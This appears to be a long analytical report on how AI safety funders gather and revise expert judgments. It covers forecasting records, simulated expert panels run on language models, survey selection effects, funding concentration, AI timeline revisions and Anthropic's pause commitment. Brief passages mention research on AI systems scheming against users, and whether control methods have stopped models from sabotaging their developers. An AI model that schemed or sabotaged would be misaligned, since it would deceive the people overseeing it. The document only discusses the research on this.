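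Judging the premise that companies will act on a warning takes different knowledge, and there are too few past cases to extend a trend from. A forecaster who always predicts "no change" will also earn a good record on institutions in quiet years, then miss the one decision that matters. When superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's premises, they accepted that powerful AI would probably arrive and disagreed with him mainly about what people would do about its failures. Their record on questions about elections and wars may well help there, but nobody has shown how much.

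Causal claims are even further from what forecasting records measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary questions from conditional ones, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election. Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead about causes. Suppose ten companies hire outside testers and one has a serious incident, while five of ten companies without testers have one. A forecaster who predicted 10% and 50% would have a perfect record. But perhaps only careful companies hire testers, and they would have had one incident in ten anyway. The funder would then gain nothing by paying for tests at careless companies, and no forecasting score would reveal this.

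To find out, the funder would need something closer to an experiment. It could offer tests to more companies than it can fund, choose among them at random, and compare how often the tested and untested companies fix dangerous behaviour that others later discover. There are too few frontier developers for a clear result, but the method could work with the many firms that build products on their models.

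### Language models as a panel

AI systems are now strong forecasters. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In a separate tournament, professional forecasters still narrowly beat the AIs (BenWilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, 2026). A language model can also answer immediately and as often as needed, so it is tempting to replace a slow, expensive expert panel with a simulated one.

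In a test of this idea published in February 2026, researchers had a language model play five experts in a Delphi study, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. They ultimately wanted to estimate quantities whose true values aren't known, such as how much AI helps criminals carry out ransomware attacks. They therefore checked the method on questions with known answers, which were how often various AI systems succeed at the tasks in three cybersecurity benchmarks.

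The simulated panels' predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real success rates in the revised version of the study (0.87 to 0.95 in the first version), and they improved as the researchers supplied more evidence. On cyber risk, GPT-5.1's estimates were within five percentage points of one human panel's on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by almost 17. Agreement was poorer on less familiar questions. The models' estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts' median.

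The five simulated experts were much less diverse than their job titles suggest. Before discussion, two characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average on one set of questions, while the same character played by two different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the difference between characters played by the same model almost vanished, but the difference between models barely changed. On a question about ransom payments, four of the five characters on each model's panel began from the wrong quantity because the briefing was ambiguous. A human panel might have made the same mistake, but it would be more likely to include someone who had handled a ransom case and could see the problem.

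These correlations therefore cannot validate an answer to a strategic question. A benchmark success rate is a defined quantity, and the briefing contained directly relevant results. But when the funder asks whether a chief executive would delay a profitable model, the relevant facts are in board papers and private conversations that no briefing includes. Agreement with human experts would not help much, since language models learn from what such experts have published and can repeat their shared assumptions. The researchers recommend the method only for estimating specified quantities from supplied evidence.

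AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and the specialists whom Astral Codex Ten consulted thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters. A simulated panel is more useful before the real one meets. For a few dollars, an organiser can run a draft questionnaire through several models and look for questions that they interpret differently.

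### When is a failure to converge informative?

When experts still disagree after discussion, they may have identified the underlying source of their disagreement, or they may have missed it. The number of rounds does not show which, but an organiser can learn more by asking each side to write out the other's case and having the other side assess it. If the worried experts say that the sceptics' version of their case is fair and complete, and the sceptics still give 0.12%, the low estimate probably comes from different priors or a different view of theoretical arguments. If the worried experts say that the version omits their main point, the panel should talk for longer.

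It also helps to know whether anything would change the participants' estimates. People who can name an event that would change their estimate, and by how much, are at least treating the question as one about evidence. Participants in the adversarial collaboration did this well. They also found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds in the coming years. The Institute thinks the more likely reason is that trusted colleagues would change their minds only if they had learned something important, though it cannot rule out deference. If deference is the reason, a panel can stay divided for years while each side waits for its own peers to change their minds.

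Some disagreement about probabilities comes from how people turn ignorance into a number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains this with a die. One side is known to have a star, and three more might have one. If one person is asked how confident to be that a star will come up, they could answer one in six, counting only the known star. If another is asked whether a star could come up, they might answer four in six. Both know the same things about the die, so exchanging evidence would not bring their answers closer. Organisers can detect this by asking each participant for the lowest and highest probabilities they consider defensible. If a sceptic's range runs from 0.01% to 10% and a worried expert's from 5% to 50%, they disagree less than their best guesses suggest.

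An organiser learns almost nothing when a brief discussion between people who have not agreed on definitions fails to change their minds. The tournament was much better, but its participants had many subjects to cover in four months. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence that the dispute does not come from simple ignorance of the other side's arguments, although its 22 selected participants are too few to show how informed people in general would respond.

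One sceptic in the project saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high. If the worried experts and the sceptics would both pay for tests of dangerous capabilities, the funder can pay for them without waiting for the two groups to agree on the probability of catastrophe.

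## How much does it matter who is asked and who pays them?

Critics of the Summit survey, the forecasting tournament and the adversarial collaboration all objected to the choice of participants. They suspected a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the people who are asked, or who answer, differ from the group that readers take them to represent. This can happen when organisers decide who counts as an expert, when they choose which experts to invite, and when some of those invited don't reply. Money can influence each of these steps, and it can also change what participants say.

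### Who counts as an expert?

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the research group surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Since 2023 it has defined an expert as anyone who recently published at one of six leading AI research venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 edition, the survey of 2,778 researchers that a commenter compared with the Summit's. The group collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the results for 1,580 researchers.

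This rule is easy to check, and organisers can't bend it to favour people they agree with. But it lets in many researchers who have hardly thought about where AI is heading, and it misses people who build the most advanced models without publishing. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey think their sample probably contains too few people from frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The invented funder most needs to hear from these people about whether a company would delay a release.

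Panels of specialists, such as the 272 people in the Delphi study behind MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), probably know the arguments much better than the typical author of a machine-learning paper. But they are a selected group, because someone who thinks the risks are small is unlikely to make a career of assessing them. People who build AI are a selected group too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers might be expected to overestimate the pace of progress, although the AI experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in language models.

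The effect of selection is easiest to see when different groups answer the same questions. Portfolio cites a comparison from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, in which the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10%. The median expert in turn expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

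"Policy expert" is an even looser label. Povaddo's *The Tipping Point Is Here* (2026) reports a survey of 301 people who work on public policy, including legislators, their staff, advocates and analysts. In the United States, 41% of respondents said that AI poses an existential threat to humanity, compared with 29% in Europe. The two groups may well view the risk differently, but the answers don't show by how much, because someone could say "yes" whether they put the chance of extinction at 2% or 50%.

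### Are safety specialists more worried than other researchers?

They seem to be, but the surveys asked different questions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues, December 2024 (AI Impacts) | Extinction from AI, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no deadline | Median 10% |
| Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
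| AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median about 3% |
| 272 specialists in AI risk, late 2025 (MIT FutureTech) | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm by 2030, for each of 24 risks | Mean above 10% for 18 risks |

The Summit's median is two and a half times that of the AI venue authors, even though the Summit's question had a deadline, which should lower the answer. The Summit's median could be higher partly because the authors could count disempowerment only if it was as bad as extinction, and because they answered 14 months earlier. Selection probably explains much of the remaining gap, since the Summit invited people for their work on existential risk, but measuring how much would require asking both groups the same question at the same time. The 272 specialists' answers aren't comparable with either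 group's, because their threshold for catastrophe was far lower and their deadline far closer.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the choice of group does. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their date for a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation was 2098. Attendees of the Summit gave 2033 for systems able to automate more than 90% of roles, a definition that falls somewhere between the survey's two. Their date is therefore either nine or 65 years earlier than the wider field's, depending on which survey question is used for the comparison.

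The format of a question can also make the same people look worried or relaxed. Portfolio reports that 83% of the researchers thought AI helping to spread false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Someone can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10% chance and still name something else as their main concern.

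### Who replies?

AI Impacts writes to every author it can find an address for at the six venues, so its own contacts have little influence on who is invited. But only 15% of those invited responded in 2023, and 10% in the latest edition. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, one reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey.

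AI Impacts bases its reply mostly on the 2023 data. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid, which gave people without strong views a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit when they saw questions about extinction. At most 10.3% said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share of safety specialists. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

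This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence about the effect of unworried researchers staying away. An informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents avoided the survey because of their opinions, though AI Impacts doubts that the share is so high. If it is, these people would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the true median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the replies, which in 2023 was still 5%.

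In the latest edition of the survey, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave extinction or a comparable outcome at least a 10% chance. That is about 760 people, or 4% of the 19,874 addresses on the invitation list. Without an assumption about those who did not reply, the survey shows only that these 760 people hold this view. That is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works on AI worries about such outcomes, which is the first use AI Impacts suggests for such numbers. The claim that half of all AI researchers see at least a 10% chance also requires assuming that the other 90% think much as the respondents do.

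The rise in the median from 5% to 10% between the two editions also deserves some caution. People tend to give round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median from one round number to another. In this case, 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher, so the median would have been below 10% if two in every hundred respondents had answered below 10% instead.

Interviews can add another stage of selection if the organisers choose which ones to publish. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes 22 interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, 12 of which it had published. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. The organisers admit that they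 recruited through their own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews help explain why some well-placed people are alarmed, but they don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

### What do shared sources do to a panel?

Even a perfectly chosen panel may know less than its size suggests, because experts read each other's work. If *n* people are equally accurate on average and the correlation between their errors averages ρ (the Greek letter rho), the mean of their estimates is only as accurate as the mean of

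*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

people whose errors have nothing to do with each other. A ρ of 0 means that one person's mistake tells you nothing about another's, and a ρ of 1 means that everyone makes the same mistake. The reason is that each person's error has a part that others share and a part that is theirs alone. Averaging many answers makes the individual parts cancel out but leaves the shared part untouched.

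For the 59 respondents to the Summit survey and a ρ of 0.3, the formula gives 59 ÷ 18.4, or about 3.21. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody can yet measure the errors in forecasts about 2100. Inviting more people of the same kind would hardly help. Ten more would raise the result to 3.22, and an unlimited number to only 3.33.

Ten people from outside the first group could help a great deal. If their errors also had a correlation of 0.3 with each other but none with the first group's, they would be worth 2.7 independent opinions by themselves. Averaging each group separately, and then averaging the two results, would give the equivalent of 5.9 independent opinions. Real outsiders read some of the same news as insiders, so the gain would be smaller. The calculation still suggests that an organiser with money for ten more interviews should spend it on people outside the original circle.

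Language models are an extreme case of shared sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction. According to the paper, the answers are not independent and probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Citing the models' answers to support the researchers' estimates might therefore count some of the same researchers twice.

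Experts interviewed separately can still echo the same few sources. In the 2023 and 2024 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed the surge to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. If he is right about the cause, the interviewees' endorsements trace back to a handful of people. But each researcher may instead have found the idea promising on its merits. An organiser can look for shared influences by asking all participants which three documents or people most influenced their answer and counting how often the same names appear.

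Questions, like the people who answer them, can overlap. MIT FutureTech warns against adding up its experts' probabilities for different risks, because the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact. The 18 risks with probabilities above 10% are therefore far from separate.

The formula concerns the accuracy of an average, so it is no argument against a small panel that looks for missing premises.

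### Why can one objection outweigh several endorsements?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the funder is 60% confident in an assumption and asks an insider about it. The insider would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and, because insiders tend to share the field's premises, 70% of the time if it were false. Out of 100 such assumptions, 60 would be true and 40 false. The insider would endorse 54 of the true ones and 28 of the false ones, so an endorsement raises the funder's confidence to 54 ÷ 82, or about 66%. The insider would object to 6 of the true ones and 12 of the false ones, so an objection lowers it to 6 ÷ 18, or about 33%.

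An answer carries more information when the person was unlikely to give it. If five such insiders answered independently, and four endorsed the assumption while one objected, the funder should end up 58% confident, slightly less than before it asked, even though a simple count would show 80% support. The four endorsements would be weaker evidence still if they all came from the same essay.

The same reasoning applies to people with other loyalties. All the inputs below are invented, and the funder starts at 60% each time.

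| Who answers | Endorses it if true | Endorses it if false | Confidence after an endorsement | Confidence after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider | 90% | 70% | 66% | 33% |
| A grantee who fears losing money | 98% | 90% | 62% | 23% |
| A known critic of the field | 30% | 10% | 82% | 54% |

A critic's objection changes the funder's view little because the funder expected it, but a critic's endorsement is stronger evidence than an insider's. None of this means that objections are usually right. The funder learns nothing from someone who objects to every assumption, true or false, unless the reasons are good. The funder can check reasons, so an objection that cites a fact should count for more than any of these percentages.

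### Does concentrated funding make people less candid?

Funding for AI safety is highly concentrated. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, 80,000 Hours says that Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. It cites an estimate that Coefficient Giving provided well over half of all funding through 2024. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter, Campos and Schiff argue that a movement with a few wealthy donors depends on them and is exposed to the risks they bring, as the collapse of FTX demonstrated. Grantmakers also get little feedback on their strategies, so a mistaken premise at the largest funder could go uncorrected for years and shape the work of most of the people it might ask for advice.

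Some direct evidence suggests that money distorts what funders hear. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that applicants flatter them, stretch the truth, and treat passing remarks as conditions for a grant. One said that "it can be hard to believe positive feedback". These reports concern applications. It is plausible, but not established, that the same people hold back when a funder consults them about its strategy.

 

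If they do, the second row of the table applies, and an endorsement from a frightened grantee raises the funder's confidence in the assumption from 60% to only 62%. An honest objection would be strong evidence against the assumption, but the funder would rarely hear one, since nine in ten such grantees would endorse even a false assumption. A funder could measure how much fear changes the answers by asking a random half of its grantees under its own name, having an independent organiser put the same questions anonymously to the other half, and comparing how many object.

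Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and of the news outlet Transformer, and both disclose this in their articles criticising how the field works. The fact that they published these articles suggests that dependence on a funder does not silence everyone, but we cannot tell from them what other grantees chose to leave out. AI Impacts has responded to a similar suspicion about its surveys by saying that money for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. That is a fair reply to a charge of deliberate slanting, but funders could still influence which questions people think are worth asking.

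Funders also consult each other. 80,000 Hours lists conversations with peers among the usual ways to judge a grant, and advises grantmakers to consider that other funders may have had good reasons to pass over a proposal. This is sensible for each funder individually, but it can make their errors correlated. If five funders reject a project and their errors have an illustrative correlation of 0.6, the five rejections provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent ones, though the field might conclude that the idea had failed five tests.

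New donors may soon make the field less dependent on one funder. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once the two companies are publicly traded. But these donors' wealth would depend on the companies that outside testers examine.

### Would written criteria help?

In June 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group, which had just closed for lack of money, published a criticism of how AI safety funders choose grants. He had looked up the staff of the five largest institutional funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. He counted about four people with a research background for every one with experience of political advocacy, and suspected that this tilted grants towards research. He also published his rejection letters, which contained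 no scores. He wanted funders to publish their criteria, score applications on each one, and explain any decision that departed from the total score.

Open Philanthropy did give reasons in its letter, including the scarcity of money for lobbying groups and doubts about this group's record. A manager at another fund replied that no working fund has formal criteria, and that his own fund deliberately employs people with different principles. Others argued that nobody can reliably estimate the cost-effectiveness of such grants, or that applicants would pursue any targets for their own sake, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

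The critic had an obvious interest, and a former colleague later concluded that the group's own mistakes, such as hiring too fast, had mattered more than he first thought. Still, the informality is well documented. The claim that it leads to worse grants is plausible but unproven. The best argument for written criteria, as a way to test assumptions, is that outsiders can object to them. If a funder's form gives ten points for research quality and two for political skill, an adviser can ask why. But using a form can't correct a premise shared by everyone who fills it in.

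### What can company employees say?

Company staff know things that outsiders can't find out, but their employers control much of what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former researcher there also said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. This is testimony about one company, and the first speaker was anonymous, so readers can't judge how typical it is. If researchers do avoid projects for this reason, a survey of published papers would not detect it.

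The direction of the bias is not obvious. A company may want to play down harms, but Transformer argues that AI companies also use warnings about catastrophe to present themselves as the responsible developers. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a company pays her. Former employees are freer to speak, but those who left in protest are also a selected group. A statement is most informative when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when an engineer admits that their company's safety test would miss a certain danger.

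### Is the field too insular?

Transformer describes AI safety as a field that built its own training programmes, funders and publishing outlets because universities were too slow and poor. Its members often work in the same few buildings and sometimes live together. A founder and several researchers at METR came from frontier companies, and METR has also hired former staff of Coefficient Giving. Campos and Schiff repeat a comparison of these ties to close friendships between environmental activists and oil executives. They think such ties may make it harder to fund work that AI companies would see as hostile, and they call the potential for conflicts of interest real.

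These ties exist, but their effect on anyone's judgement is mostly inferred. The attendees of the 2026 Summit ranked corporate advocacy among the sub-fields that most needed resources, so friendship with company staff had not stopped them from wanting it. Researchers who study claims that AI systems scheme against their users have made a more specific criticism. They compared research on scheming to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. They noted that a small, overlapping group had written most of the papers on scheming, and warned of a constant risk of groupthink. Their criticism is useful because others can check it by rereading the transcripts.

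Insiders defend their habits as faster. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is like three years at the frontier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for his team, said it is far easier to work with people he already knows than to vet a stranger. Traditional peer review is also a poor standard of comparison in computer science, because overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Campos and Schiff add that close ties with companies may have helped the movement learn about policy and get leading chief executives to sign a public statement on extinction risk.

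These are good reasons to work with familiar people on an urgent experiment, but weaker reasons to consult only them about a premise. A consultation takes weeks at most, and a wrong premise can misdirect years of grants.

### What can organisers do about it?

The easiest remedy is to collect each expert's answers privately before any discussion. This takes little more than a form, but it can't undo the influence of having read the same essays for years.

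Anonymity also limits the pressure to conform, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes of the study of 272 experts. But it prevents readers from seeing who has a stake in an answer, and in a small field a distinctive comment may still identify its author. The organiser can keep names private and publish each person's type of employer and main source of funding, as long as the groups are large enough to hide individuals. Grantees also have to trust that their funder will never see the raw answers, so someone other than the funder should hold them.

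The organiser of a consultation should ideally be independent of the funder, which is hard to arrange when one organisation funds more than half of the field. An organiser from outside AI safety might ask naive questions and miss the significance of an answer. An easier safeguard is for the funder to agree in advance on the questions and the rule for choosing participants, and to commit to publishing the results whatever they are. The funder then has few chances to influence the outcome, even if it pays for the work.

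Outside critics are the most valuable people to add, but also the most expensive, because they need time to learn the arguments and many of their objections will be ones that insiders answered long ago. Famous critics may also have built careers on their position, just as insiders have on theirs. The funder can reduce wasted effort by paying critics to read the plan first, then asking them which premise they think is most likely to fail and what evidence would change their minds.

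None of these measures replaces insiders, who have *tacit knowledge*, practical understanding that people gain from doing a job and seldom write down. A former release manager may know that a company fixes its launch date before testing starts, and that only two executives can move it. Sceptical professors could not supply that fact, however many were asked. The invented funder should therefore ask company staff how release decisions happen, then give that account, without names, to people outside the field and ask whether the plan would still work. It should report the two groups' answers separately, because in a pooled result the larger group's answers could hide the smaller group's objections.

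## How are assumptions revised after feedback?

Planners who hear a good objection to one of their assumptions have four reasonable responses. They can

- drop the assumption, along with the parts of the plan that depend on it,
- narrow it to the cases where it still looks true,
- keep it with a lower credence, or
- keep it and hedge, by preparing for its failure.

Suppose an adviser persuades the invented funder that companies often ignore test results. If the funder dropped its assumption that companies act on those results, it would end grants for tests whose results only the company sees. It could instead narrow the assumption to the claim that companies fix problems when the fix is cheap. If it only lowered its credence in the assumption, that could still change a close choice between two grants. It could also hedge by paying to train government inspectors while the testing continues.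 One objection can justify several of these responses at once.

Planners can also change the wording but not the decision, which is easy to mistake for learning. The funder might now write in its strategy document that test results "create pressure for action" while giving the same money to the same grantees for the same work. Keeping the decision can be reasonable if the objection is weak or the decision doesn't depend on the assumption, but the planners should be able to say why. Readers can't check a revision without a reason. For example, Carlsmith doubled his estimate of the risk without saying which premise had changed.

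### A forecast that moved in both directions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group did not think 2027 was the median date, but argued that it was plausible and supported this with a model of when AI would take over programming at AI companies. The model extended a trend in AI systems' *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate.

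Two months later, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. AI 2027 had put about 40% on a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. titotal pointed out that even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would still predict superhuman coders before the end of 2029.

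The choice of curve matters greatly even with sensible inputs. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, thought AI would need a horizon of about ten years. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, assuming 2,000 hours in a working year. Those doublings would take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but only 37 months if each is 10% shorter than the last. Yet the model used the 10% figure with no range of uncertainty, and titotal found little evidence for it.

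One of their arguments for the curve even counted against it. They had taken the fact that companies were releasing models sooner after training as a sign of faster growth. But a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, because outsiders see newer models sooner after they are trained. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

#### What the authors changed

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500, promised corrections, and kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first said the critique would not significantly move their median date, but Lifland later added a note that the resulting changes plausibly would. Both also admitted they hadn't had time to study titotal's objections to one component, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which seemed intuitively reasonable to them.

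That component contained the largest error. In December 2025 the group released a new model, which predicts superhuman coders about five years later than the old one did when both use Lifland's values. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes about two of those years to a smaller speed-up from AI-assisted research. The old model had implicitly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find, and a bug had inflated the speed-up. Three other new estimates account for about a year each: the time-horizon trend, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. The group reports that better modelling changed its views more than new data did.

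The authors' own forecasts changed less than the model's, because they had already allowed for its flaws. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April dates apply the shift of about a year and a half announced in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

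| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the original model, with an allowance for its possible errors |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
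| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little further change |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding than expected |

The group revised its assumptions largely because of criticism and its own checking in 2025, and mostly because of events in 2026. In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed what would change his mind. For example, he would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends kept their pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He thought the benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two. By April, new models had kept up the fast trend, so he moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would. Readers could check this revision against the list he had written beforehand.

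The objection about the curve's shape took longer to lead to a change. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) raised a similar objection to the new model, in which a single parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33. In August, 14 months after titotal's critique, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called this kind of disagreement a huge weakness of the project's method. The project began to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, but its dates moved only slightly.

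The same update narrowed the forecasts to when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as technically feasible and no government slowed it. The group acknowledged that it had been unclear about this, and that some authors' assumptions had differed from what its documents implied. This matters more to a policy adviser than a one-year shift in the dates, because an adviser cannot tell from a forecast that leaves out government action whether a law would arrive in time.

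*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed titotal's challenge but found it too strict in places about how closely a model must fit past data. That complaint is fair where data are scarce, but it doesn't justify leaving out the uncertainty in a parameter that could double the waiting time.

Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out. The team considered moving the story back a year but kept the original dates because they judged that rewriting it would take a lot of time and would not change its implications. A funder whose grant pays off only if AGI arrives after 2030 would have had to take the same revision more seriously.

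### What became of the plan of 2024?

A forecast has a number that people can watch. The assumptions behind a whole field's strategy are harder to follow, because few people write them down while they still believe them. *Have we already lost?* (2026) tries to reconstruct some of them. Its author, who had co-written the 2023 blog post that proposed responsible scaling policies, describes the plan as it looked in mid-2024:

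1. Buy time, mainly through voluntary promises by companies to hold back if their models became dangerous.
2. Build AI that is capable enough to help with safety research, but not so capable that imperfect methods of control fail.
3. Turn that help into technical and policy solutions.

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that there might be enough political will for promises that took effect once the danger was clear. It also assumed that people could not solve the technical problems in time without AI's help, and that they could get useful work out of fairly weak systems. The author thinks people put the least effort into the last step, which many hoped to improvise.

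*Have we already lost?* still answers no, but by April 2026 its author had largely given up on voluntary promises. Anthropic had just loosened its policy, and other companies' policies had been less strict from the start, with many not mentioning withdrawal of a model at all. Progress had also been fast enough that the author could no longer rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, which left less time to gain. The assumption that weak systems could do useful work had held up better. Improvised alignment and control methods had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected, and the author had not seen models sabotage the companies that built them (*Have we already lost?*).

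Events prompted this revision. The essay doesn't describe anyone persuading its author that promises would fail. It also gives no probabilities from 2024, so we can't tell whether the author once gave the promises an 80% chance of holding or a 30% chance. An 80% estimate would have been a much larger mistake. Memory is a poor substitute for a record because a failed assumption tends to look naive afterwards.

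Readers disputed whether this had ever been the field's plan. One said it was the plan of Constellation, a research centre where many AI safety researchers work, and that others had worked to keep different plans alive. Readers also disputed the author's claim that the community no longer really exists independently of Anthropic. One commenter thought this was false for governance and public opinion but plausible for technical work, which often needs access to the largest models. Someone reviewing assumptions alone tests the ones they remember, so these objections are a useful addition to the author's review.

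#### A warning from 2025

Anton Leicht had challenged part of the policy strategy a year earlier in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, arguing that the successes of 2023 depended on two conditions that no longer held. At the time, politicians knew they did not understand AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it and who also recommended caution. The experts also seemed neutral. By 2025, politicians believed they understood the subject, and a quick search would show which side an expert had taken in earlier fights over regulation.

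He also examined three ways to get a politician to act without those advantages, and thought none was available to AI safety. Voters supported safety rules in polls but ranked other issues far higher. Democrats were not campaigning on the subject, though Republicans associated it with them. Quiet deals between the parties work best for measures that carry little political risk, and many safety proposals were politically risky.

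Leicht gives the clearest account of how revision fails when only the wording changes. Some advocates had proposed to talk about "AI security" instead of "AI safety" because Republicans like the word. He expected officials to notice that the same people were asking for the same laws. He thought a new name could help only after the agenda changed, and he asked which of their 2023 recommendations the advocates were willing to give up. Any planner can use the same test: if the funder claims to have revised its strategy, a sceptical colleague should be able to ask which grant it has stopped making.

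Leicht's own premises also need checking. He advised against spending political capital on state laws, which he thought were unlikely to affect what the leading developers do, and Illinois's audit law will be a test of that view. An adviser who accepted his whole argument in 2025 and never rechecked it could end up replacing one outdated plan with another.

### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

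Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the model for many of the promises in the 2024 plan, began in September 2023. It set capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

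Anthropic (2026) explains the change by reviewing what the old policy was supposed to achieve. The policy met some of its aims. It pushed staff to build stronger defences against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks.

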